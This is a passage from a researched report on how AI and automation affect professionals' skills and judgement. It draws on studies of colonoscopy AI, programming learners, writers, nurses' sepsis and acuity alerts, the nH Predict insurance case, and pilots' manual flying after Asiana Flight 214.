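| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly from before AI to after it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but the gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. Some doctors in this group with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from roughly a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a modest loss is still possible.

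The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would make it mainly a loss of habit.

The speed of the Polish decline also suggests a change in habit rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change within a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but a few months of using AI is also unlikely to have destroyed those skills. Expecting help may be enough to make people less careful. They cite a study in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

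The Norwegian result may have a less reassuring explanation. The AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been less enthusiastic about the software, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If so, their doubts kept them from depending on the tool, but nobody measured what they thought of it.

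*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, which it describes as an early signal. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

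### Learning to program with AI

The evidence is stronger that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place, because researchers have tested this in randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a library they had never used before, a collection of ready-made code for handling several operations at once. Half could use a chatbot that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

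The chatbot lowered people's scores without making them significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill programmers most need for checking AI code. People without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves.

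Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
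| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions and gradually handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the keenest learners may have asked the most questions. Still, the bottom row is a concern for anyone who expects checking AI-assisted work to protect their skills, because those four people checked a lot while relying on the chatbot for most of the thinking.

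People who have AI write code may also understand less of their own program. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited the code directly and others with a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built a more accurate game but did much worse on questions about what their code contained and how it worked. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically understood less than those who did not.

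Students who used the agent reported weaker understanding, but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. That was reasonable for a one-off game whose code they did not know they would need to explain. Poor understanding would cause more problems for a programmer who has to repair the same system next month, but knowing about it wouldn't necessarily make her work differently.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) measures how closely students attend to their code by whether they can recall a line of it. Straight after programming, 85% of students who had worked without AI could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later quiz, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The AI users had also spent about a third less time on the tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Remembering a line isn't the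 same as being able to judge a program, but it is hard to defend or question a decision you can't remember.

All these experiments measure learning or understanding over minutes or hours. A junior programmer who works this way for five years will probably end up with a weaker grasp of programming, but this is an inference. She might instead pick up the missing knowledge later, when something breaks.

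### Giving up sooner

People can very quickly lose the habit of working things out. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People who had used it did worse on these than those who hadn't, and were more likely to skip them.

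The participants can hardly have forgotten how fractions work over 12 problems. Skipping a problem carried no penalty, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of lower motivation. Some people may just have been annoyed at losing their help. It is also unclear whether the effect lasted beyond the session. The effect would matter more in a job where AI is nearly always available, since the employee would seldom need to persist.

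Shen and Tamkin saw an extreme form of the habit in trial runs for their experiment. In an early run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next, with stricter instructions, about 25% still did. These were paid online workers in a hurry, so their behaviour may reflect pay more than dependence. But it suggests that telling professionals to practise without AI may not be enough.

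In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they less often reached deep focus, stepped through code to find a fault or talked problems over with colleagues, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they solved hard problems independently about as often as before. If that is accurate, they have cut back on many of the routines around difficult work but still do the work itself. They may be overestimating their independence, though, because people like to believe this about themselves.

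### Copying drafts and losing confidence

Confidence affects whether a professional uses a skill she still has. An editor who doubts her ear for language may leave an awkward AI-written sentence alone, even though she could improve it.

Researchers tested this with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, as described in Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*. Each did two writing tasks typical of their job. For the first, the researchers told some to write without AI, some to use AI to develop their own ideas, and some to copy and paste AI's answers. Everyone wrote the second without AI.

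Compared with writing by hand, copying lowered people's confidence in their ability to do the work without AI by nearly 10% and their sense that the text was theirs by nearly 20%. Their confidence was still lower after the second task. People who had worked on their own ideas with AI felt much the same as those who had written by hand.

This experiment resembles a strict AI mandate, because people were told to copy the answers whatever they thought of them. Passive use seems to affect people even when they don't choose it. However, the experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes, and lower confidence isn't the same as lower skill. Someone who sees AI write a better letter than hers may now be judging her own writing more accurately.

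At first, the copiers' enjoyment of the work and satisfaction with the result were up to 29% higher. When they went back to writing by hand, their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written by hand throughout. This could help explain why someone who was content to write her own reports a year ago now finds writing them tedious, even if she can do it as well as ever.

### Does distrust lead to better checking?

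Research on older kinds of automation gives little reason to think that professionals' awareness of a tool's faults is enough to protect their judgement. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also linked complacency, a related problem in which people monitor a machine too little, to handling several tasks at once.

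Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, explain that checking a finished product is hard because the person has to reconstruct steps she would have known had she done the task herself, and she has less attention to spare for this when she is busy. They describe air traffic controllers who detected conflicts between aircraft better without automation than with unreliable automation. Operators in a spacecraft simulator missed failures because they followed recommendations without assessing them properly.

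The same seems to happen with AI-written code. One programmer they quote did not see an error immediately because the AI had written the code and the programmer did not understand it as well. Distrust would prompt such a programmer to look for the error, but it wouldn't help them understand the code.

A survey of office workers gives more support to the idea that distrust protects judgement. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who use generative AI at work about particular tasks they had used it for. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. But they were rating their own critical thinking, which is hard to observe. A distrustful person may remember her doubts and be unaware of the errors she missed. Shen and Tamkin also caution that such surveys may not capture what AI use causes.

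Another survey has the same limits. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the United States. Six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking". Those who challenged its answers or added their own research felt more confident. Challenging AI may preserve confidence, or confident people may be more willing to challenge it.

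The older experiments and the newer surveys are compatible if distrust makes people willing to check and heavy workloads make them unable to.

### Writers who see AI as a rival

The most direct evidence on whether hostility to AI preserves skill comes from a survey of 403 American writing professionals. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) asked the writers how much they saw AI as a rival and how much as a collaborator, and whether they now put more or less effort into developing 21 skills than before they used AI.

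Writers who saw AI as more of a rival reported putting more effort into their skills. On seven-point scales, each extra point of rivalry went with about 0.23 points more effort. Seeing AI as a collaborator went with higher productivity and job satisfaction, but not with more effort on skills overall.

Rivalry by itself may not be enough, however. Varanasi and colleagues also divided the writers into four groups:

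| Group | Writers | Effort on skills, compared with the first group | Job satisfaction, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rival nor collaborator | 65 | – | – |
| Rival only | 84 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Collaborator only | 108 | No significant difference | Higher |
| Both | 146 | Higher | No significant difference |

Only the writers who saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator reported significantly more effort than those who saw it as neither. They may be like athletes who train with a strong competitor. Writers who saw AI only as a rival had the lowest opinion of its abilities, so they may have felt less need to improve.

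The paper's introduction describes writers with a mainly rivalrous attitude as less satisfied and under greater strain. The analysis supports this only weakly, because rivalry had no significant link with satisfaction and the survey did not measure strain. If rivalry has a downside, it seems to be that these writers miss the higher satisfaction of people who simply enjoy working with AI.

Varanasi and colleagues questioned each writer only once, so they can't show that seeing AI as a rival caused the extra effort. Writers who already worked hard on their craft may be quicker to see AI as a threat to it. Poets and authors were also more likely than technical writers to see AI as a rival, and their work may demand more practice. A better test would follow the same writers for several years and have editors judge anonymized samples of the writers' work done without AI.

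Effort and skill are different. A writer can see AI as a rival without distrusting it, and may do so precisely because its work is good.

The written answers show how an employer can weaken the protection. One copywriter did formulaic work for an agency that required AI, and said it took some of the "spark" out of the process. As a result, the copywriter wrote, "I don't invest the same type of energy that I used to." The copywriter recognised the loss but still put in less effort, because the work no longer rewarded it.

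### Losing authority while the skill remains

The Polish doctors could remove a growth whether or not the AI had marked it, yet their unaided performance fell. Supervisors at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline still had the skill to judge cases, but to avoid criticism they ordered investigations they thought were needless. So a professional's unaided performance and authority can weaken separately.

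An employer can restore authority quickly by changing a rule, though staff may need time to believe the employer means it. But restoring a skill takes practice, as airlines know from pilots who rarely fly by hand.

Each loss could plausibly lead to the next. If a supervisor knows she will follow the score anyway, she has less reason to read the family's file closely. After a few years of skimming files, she may be worse at spotting a misleading score, and her employer would then have a good reason to limit her authority further. No study described here has followed the same people through these steps, so the sequence is a hypothesis. Distrust of the tool wouldn't prevent the first step, because the supervisor already disagrees with the tool and follows its score anyway.

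### Skills that people can afford to lose

Professionals can give up some skills without losing much. A technical writer in the survey by Varanasi and colleagues no longer memorises style guides, because AI checks for consistency, and spends the time on more valuable work. The writers used AI least for tasks in which they considered themselves expert, so many are presumably still practising what they do best. But some had stopped developing skills they had only half learned, and one relied on AI instead of learning any new skills.

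A skill is fairly safe to give up if people can recognise a bad result without it and can wait when the tool is unavailable. Memorising a style guide meets both conditions, because anyone can look up the rule. Finding adenomas does not meet the first, because a doctor who can't spot them can't tell when the software has missed one.

Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose that doctors working alone find adenomas in 28% of patients. With AI they find them in 34%, but without it they now find them in only 22%. Patients as a whole are better off if the AI is on for more than half of the examinations. If it is on for 95%, doctors find adenomas in 33.4% of patients overall. The remaining 5% of patients get worse care than before. A hospital could reduce that harm by postponing examinations when the system is down. This calculation fails if the AI can stop working properly without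 anyone noticing, because patients would then depend on the doctors' weakened skills.

AI can also teach. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 54 people learned to program with one of three AI systems. One was an ordinary assistant. The other two withheld complete solutions, and one of these, AI Cosmos, also gave learners a place to write, run and fix their own code. People using AI Cosmos learned the most, regardless of how much they knew at the start. Its developers ran the experiment, and no group learned without AI, so the result doesn't show that AI Cosmos is better than a good textbook or teacher.

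People may not learn much from using tools built to get work done. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while the software was pointing them out. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but found no significant sign that it had.

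## What has happened in hospitals, health insurance and aviation?

Nurses and insurance staff have described following software they thought was wrong about a patient, because a protocol or a performance target left them little choice. Pilots, by contrast, mostly trusted their automation, but some airlines encouraged them to use it so much that they got too little practice flying without it. Most of these tools are older than ChatGPT, and some have done a lot of good. Certain hospital alerts have probably saved lives, and flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated.

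### Nurses and the acuity score

Many American hospitals use software to estimate each patient's acuity, meaning how ill the patient is and how much nursing they will need. If the score is too low, the ward may get too few nurses.

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 of its members between January and March 2024. Half said their employer used software that scores patients, and 69% of those said the scores did not match their own assessments. About 12% worked with computer-generated notes for handing patients over to the next nurse, and 48% of those said the notes did not match their assessments. Among nurses whose workplaces used software to predict complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score they disagreed with.

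The union has an interest in these results because it bargains with hospitals over staffing and AI, and wants them to stop introducing AI for now. *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023) puts its membership at nearly 225,000, so only about 1% of members answered, and nurses with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Nurses who reported a mismatch could have seen one odd score a month or several every shift, and the nurse's judgement could have been the wrong one.

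Cathy Kennedy, a nurse in California and a vice-president of the union, says an acuity score can be wrong even if the formula is sound. The software relies on what nurses record, and nurses with too many patients record it late. The score then reflects the patient's condition hours earlier. If the patient has got worse since, the hospital may send too few nurses to the next shift, and those nurses fall even further behind with their records.

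Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Michigan, has seen automated handover notes that left out that a patient had Covid-19 or an extremely weak immune system. He thinks a nurse talking to a colleague would have mentioned either. Hartman and colleagues (2024) tested AI-written handover notes for emergency patients moving to a hospital ward. Doctors rated the AI notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety, compared with 4.50 for notes written by doctors, and found no life-threatening errors in the AI notes. That is a modest loss of quality, but the notes were for doctors rather than nurses, and the model tested is now old.

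Other surveys of nurses are more favourable. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* surveyed more than 500 American nurses. Nearly 65% said they used more AI tools than a year earlier, and nurses expressed strong belief in AI's potential. McKinsey advises hospitals on adopting technology, so it has an interest too. Nurses can also believe in AI's potential while objecting to a particular score they aren't allowed to correct.

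### A sepsis alert that was usually wrong

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save a patient's life, so many hospitals use software that searches patients' records for warning signs.

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can change a patient's white-cell count without infection. The hospital's rules required a blood test. Beebe could ask a doctor to approve an exception, but she feared discipline if she was mistaken, so she drew the blood.

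Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, described a more dangerous case to the Associated Press in 2025. After a sepsis alert, the protocol called for a large amount of intravenous fluid. Hart noticed that the patient was on dialysis, which meant her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient avoided the fluid only because a doctor stepped in.

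These are the nurses' own accounts, but independent research shows that doubts about such alerts can be reasonable. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, at the University of Michigan's hospital. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays:

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
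| Model gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times out of eight, but 183 of those alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly.

Whether a hospital should make nurses follow such an alert depends on what it requires them to do. Taking blood from eight people to find one with sepsis may well be worthwhile, so the rule that Beebe disliked is defensible even if she was right about her patient. Giving all eight a large amount of fluid is much riskier, because it could kill a patient whose kidneys have failed.

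Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals have to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 it released a revised version and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients. The Michigan figures therefore describe the original model and may not apply to the alerts nurses see today.

Kamran and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in the original model. It looked accurate over a patient's whole stay, but much less accurate when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, it did little better than chance. The model was probably picking up signs that staff already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A tool like this usually matches good clinicians' judgment, but adds little when they have missed something.

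### Trials in which alerts helped patients

Even a weak model can help if its alerts reach the right people. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis alerts with 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. For half of them, the alerts went to doctors, nurses and a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and had about one and a half more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

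The largest trial, with about 60,000 patients, used a much simpler tool. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced an alert to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alert was based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and it went to a nurse, who had to acknowledge it and inform a doctor. After adjustment for other differences, patients on wards with the alert were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days.

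Neither trial measured whether staff who doubted an alert acted on it anyway. The benefits could have come from alerts that flagged patients nobody had suspected of having sepsis, or that helped a worried nurse persuade a busy doctor. If some came from doctors and nurses who followed a correct alert against their own judgement, a hospital that lets staff ignore alerts freely may avoid a near miss like Hart's but lose some of this benefit.

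### Notes that an AI writes

AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, have met far less resistance. Olson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 263 doctors and other clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. The share with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. The study had no comparison group, and people who volunteer to try a tool may be inclined to like it.

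Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a more rigorous test, randomly assigning 238 doctors in Los Angeles to one of two AI scribes or to none. One scribe reduced the time doctors spent on each note by about 10%, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors said the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and reported one mild safety incident. At a 10% reduction, a doctor who takes five minutes to write a note would save half a minute, which leaves little time for extra checking.

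Omissions are a particular risk because a doctor can reread a smooth draft without noticing what is missing. Williams and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare AI-written and human-written summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. The doctors rated the overall quality about the same, but found an average of 2.9 errors per AI summary and 1.8 per human one. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. The AI summaries were unedited, whereas a doctor is supposed to correct a scribe's draft before signing it.

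These studies contain little evidence that professionals use AI tools against their own judgement. Most doctors who use AI scribes seem to want them, and they can edit the drafts. That could change if hospitals use the time saved to book more patients, leaving doctors less time to edit.

### A predicted stay becomes a target

In health insurance, former employees are much more explicit about the pressure to follow a tool. Medicare Advantage is the privately run alternative to Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. It may pay for a stay in a nursing facility after an illness or operation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers. Its tool nH Predict compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients to estimate when they will be ready to leave.

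naviHealth's care coordinators, often nurses or therapists, review a patient's progress. They can approve a longer stay but not refuse one. If they doubt that the insurance covers more time, they send the case to one of the company's doctors.

Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health publication STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that naviHealth gave coordinators a performance target tied to the tool's predictions. In 2022, their patients' total time in nursing facilities had to be within 3% of the predicted total. In 2023, naviHealth lowered the limit to less than 1%.

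Several former employees thought the tool was useful because it gave them a quick picture of a patient's condition. One supported it because most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. They objected to how managers used the prediction. One said it became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her workload. Another coordinator, who had up to 40 patients at a time, said it was impossible to process everything properly.

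UnitedHealth denies that it used the tool, or encouraged staff to use it, to refuse care. It told Ross and Herman that doctors make every decision to refuse care, following Medicare's rules. A spokesperson did not deny that the 1% target existed, but said it was one of several measures, was based on company-wide data and was never applied to an individual patient.

Even so, a target for the total can affect individuals. Suppose a coordinator has 300 patients a year and the tool predicts 10 days for each. Its predictions are right on average, but the time a patient needs typically differs from the prediction by 5 days (a standard deviation of 5). If she lets everyone stay exactly as long as they need, she has a 15% chance of exceeding the 3% limit through bad luck, and a 36% chance of exceeding the 1% limit. She can lower that risk only by sending some people home early. If the tool's predictions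 are even slightly too short on average, the risk is higher.

### What happened to patients

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. According to Ross and Herman, the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff still had to move her with a hoist. She stayed for nearly three months, which cost almost $40,000. About a month after she went home, a judge ruled that the insurer should pay in full.

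Gary Bent, recovering from brain surgery, went home in 2022 after his wife won two appeals and lost a third. The next morning he did not recognise her, and he spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. These events do not show whether a longer stay would have prevented the illness or led someone to notice it sooner.

KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that patients and care providers in several states noticed that insurers often stopped paying on the exact date the tool had predicted. Doctors could simply have been following the tool, but the pattern could also come from the timing of reviews. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a case. If reviews take place around the predicted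 date, refusals will cluster there even if each doctor judges the case independently.

Internal company messages from 2021, which Ross and Herman obtained, give reason to doubt that the doctors exercised independent judgement. Employees complained that doctors had overturned their recommendations for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read every document.

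The system also has benefits. Nursing facilities have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and a paper that naviHealth's managers helped write reported savings of more than 20% per case. But naviHealth has published no study of whether patients recover as well when they leave on the predicted date.

### Allegations and findings about nH Predict

The most widely quoted figure about nH Predict, a 90% error rate, is an allegation from a lawsuit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that it is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' account, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, presumably those with the strongest cases, so the figure is almost no evidence of how often the other refusals were wrong.

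Official investigations have better data, though mostly about whether patients could enter a facility, not how long they could stay:

- Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority's staff, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after hospital in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The report does not settle whether software or people caused the rise.
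- HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, from the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests from June 2024. naviHealth refused 14% of requests to enter a nursing facility, compared with 11% at insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed against naviHealth's refusals, insurers reversed 97% of them.

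Across all the insurers that the inspector general studied, patients appealed 18% of refusals and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 171 of every 1,000 refusals. The share of refusals that would be reversed on appeal is therefore between 17%, if all the unappealed refusals were right, and 99%, if all of them were wrong. A reversal can result from new documents rather than an earlier mistake.

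These figures also may not measure the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealth told the court that coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, and that its doctors never relied on it to refuse them. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024, according to a letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). If the company is right about when coordinators stopped using the tool, removing it did not reduce refusals. The tool may have had little influence on admissions, or the staff may have learned what their employer wanted and no longer needed a prediction to act on it.

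The lawsuit may eventually provide better evidence. The family of Gene Lokken, who died after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his care, is suing UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, along with other patients and relatives. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims but let two continue, both about whether the company broke its contract. Its policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

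In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators (*Order*, 2026). The records could show whether coordinators risked their jobs by departing from the predictions of the company's nH Predict tool. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's code or data. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines who gets coverage.

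No court has answered that question as of early December 2026. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask to represent everyone affected. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027, four years after it began.

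### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall just short of the runway in San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear and the aircraft worked as designed. But the airport had switched off the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down, so the pilots had to judge their descent largely by eye.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, reconstructed the events in its 2014 report. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the captain at the controls selected an autopilot mode that he thought would bring it down faster. Instead, the aircraft began to climb towards a higher altitude set earlier. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle. He did not realise that, in that mode, this also stopped the automatic throttle from controlling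 the speed.

The aircraft descended and slowed with its engines idling. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed in time that it was well below its target speed of 137 knots. They tried to abort the landing at less than 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach. It listed contributing factors including the complexity of the automation, Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it, and tiredness. Asiana's policy was to use automation as fully as possible, and the airline did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. The NTSB concluded that the captain would probably have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had had more practice flying the 777 manually.

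The captain had nearly 10,000 hours of experience, but only about 40 in a 777. He told investigators that he had been very worried about landing without the guidance signal. His judgement about his own skill was sound, but he said he felt he could not speak up because other pilots were managing it.

The captain wanted more automatic help than he had, and he believed the throttle was still controlling the speed, so he was not using automation against his own judgement. The accident is better evidence of what can happen when an employer's policy leaves professionals short of practice and they then have to work without the tool.

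### Which flying skills fade?

Some pilots had warned about this before the crash. Rory Kay, an airline captain who helped lead a government committee on pilot training, told the Associated Press in 2011 that pilots were "forgetting how to fly".

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how far this was true. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation was available. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

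Pilots who said their minds tended to wander while the automation flew did worse on these mental tasks. So how often pilots use automation may matter less than whether they keep following the flight in their heads. The captain of Flight 214 could move the controls well, but he lost track of what the throttle was doing.

Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and manual skills can also fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated approach by hand, and those who had practiced less in the recent past flew less precisely. Long-haul pilots were especially disadvantaged because they make only a few landings a month and share them with colleagues.

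### The regulator's advice and the safety record

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, changed its advice in January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash. It warned that constant use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft from trouble, and encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it required airlines to add exercises such as manual departures and stall recovery to their simulator training by 2019. In 2022 it published detailed guidance on maintaining pilots' manual skills and their understanding of the automation.

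Airlines don't have to follow the guidance. In 2016 the US transport department's inspector general examined how the FAA oversaw its earlier advice, and reported that the agency did not know how often airline pilots flew by hand and had no adequate way of checking whether their training maintained that skill.

A pilot who practises flying by hand on a real flight, on a quiet, clear day, accepts a slightly higher chance of a small mistake now in return for a lower chance of a fatal one later. Simulators avoid the immediate risk, but airlines must pay for the time, and pilots know that a test is coming.

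Flying has become safer even as pilots' skills have faded. Barnett and Reyes (2024) estimate that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack was one in 13.7 million per flight between 2018 and 2022, down from one in 7.9 million in the decade before and one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Automation is part of the reason, particularly systems that warn pilots about high ground or other aircraft. Better engines, training and air traffic control also helped, and nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

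Banning automation to preserve pilots' skills would almost certainly kill more people than it saved. But the record doesn't show that the pilots of Flight 214 had to lose practice for passengers to benefit from automation. Airlines can keep the automation and still make time for manual flying, as the FAA now recommends.

### Who notices a mistake, and who can safely object?

The three fields differ in how easily people can discover an error and what happens to someone who departs from the automation:

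| | Hospitals | Health insurance | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an error visible? | Often not, because the patient was already ill | Rarely to staff, who may never learn what happened after discharge | A crash is, but a fading skill is not |
| Who investigates? | Researchers and the hospitals themselves | Appeal bodies, journalists, Congress and the courts | A permanent independent agency |
| What protects someone who overrides? | Local rules, a supportive doctor or a union | Little, according to former employees | The captain's legal authority and confidential reporting |

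A death from sepsis on a hospital ward may be due to the infection, a late alert, a nurse who ignored it or a staff shortage. Wong and colleagues could detect the weakness of Epic's model only by comparing thousands of records, and hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Insurance errors are even harder to find, because a coordinator who sends a patient home on the predicted date sees that the target was met but does not see the consequences, as the patient's family does.

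Aviation investigators had recordings of the flight and the crew's voices, and published their conclusions within a year. Their job was to prevent future accidents, not to decide who should pay. In the nH Predict case, the people with access to the evidence are opponents in a lawsuit. Each has a reason to disclose only what helps its side, and a settlement could leave the main question unanswered.

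American pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the FAA generally won't punish an unintentional violation that did not involve an accident or a crime. These reports make it possible to learn from errors that did no harm. A nurse who overrides an alert, or a coordinator who resists a predicted discharge date, usually has to raise the problem with the organisation that chose the software. Most of the former naviHealth employees who spoke to Ross and Herman did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

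But formal protection may not be enough to change what people do. A captain has the legal authority to abandon any landing that looks unsafe, and many airlines promise not to punish pilots for it. Yet the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3% of approaches that failed to meet their airline's safety criteria. Nearly all of the other 97% ended in a normal landing, which probably taught the pilots that they could safely ignore the criteria again.

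## Could many small compromises remove human judgement from an organisation or a society?

An organisation can drift slowly into unsafe practice when many of its people learn that breaking a rule usually does no harm, as the pilots did when they ignored their airlines' landing criteria. Each step seems reasonable at the time. Using AI against one's own judgement can be one of those steps, because a professional who passes on a draft she hasn't checked properly will usually get away with it.

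Many small compromises can leave an organisation with much less human checking than anyone intended. A whole society might also lose its influence over important decisions this way, but that is far less certain, because the evidence from workplaces covers only the first steps of the argument.

### Why practice moves towards the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes three limits within which any organisation works. It goes bankrupt if costs rise too far, its staff can't cope if the workload gets too heavy, and someone gets hurt if practice becomes too lax. Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff keep their work bearable by finding easier ways to do it. Both habits push everyday practice towards the safety limit, and people often don't know exactly where that limit is.

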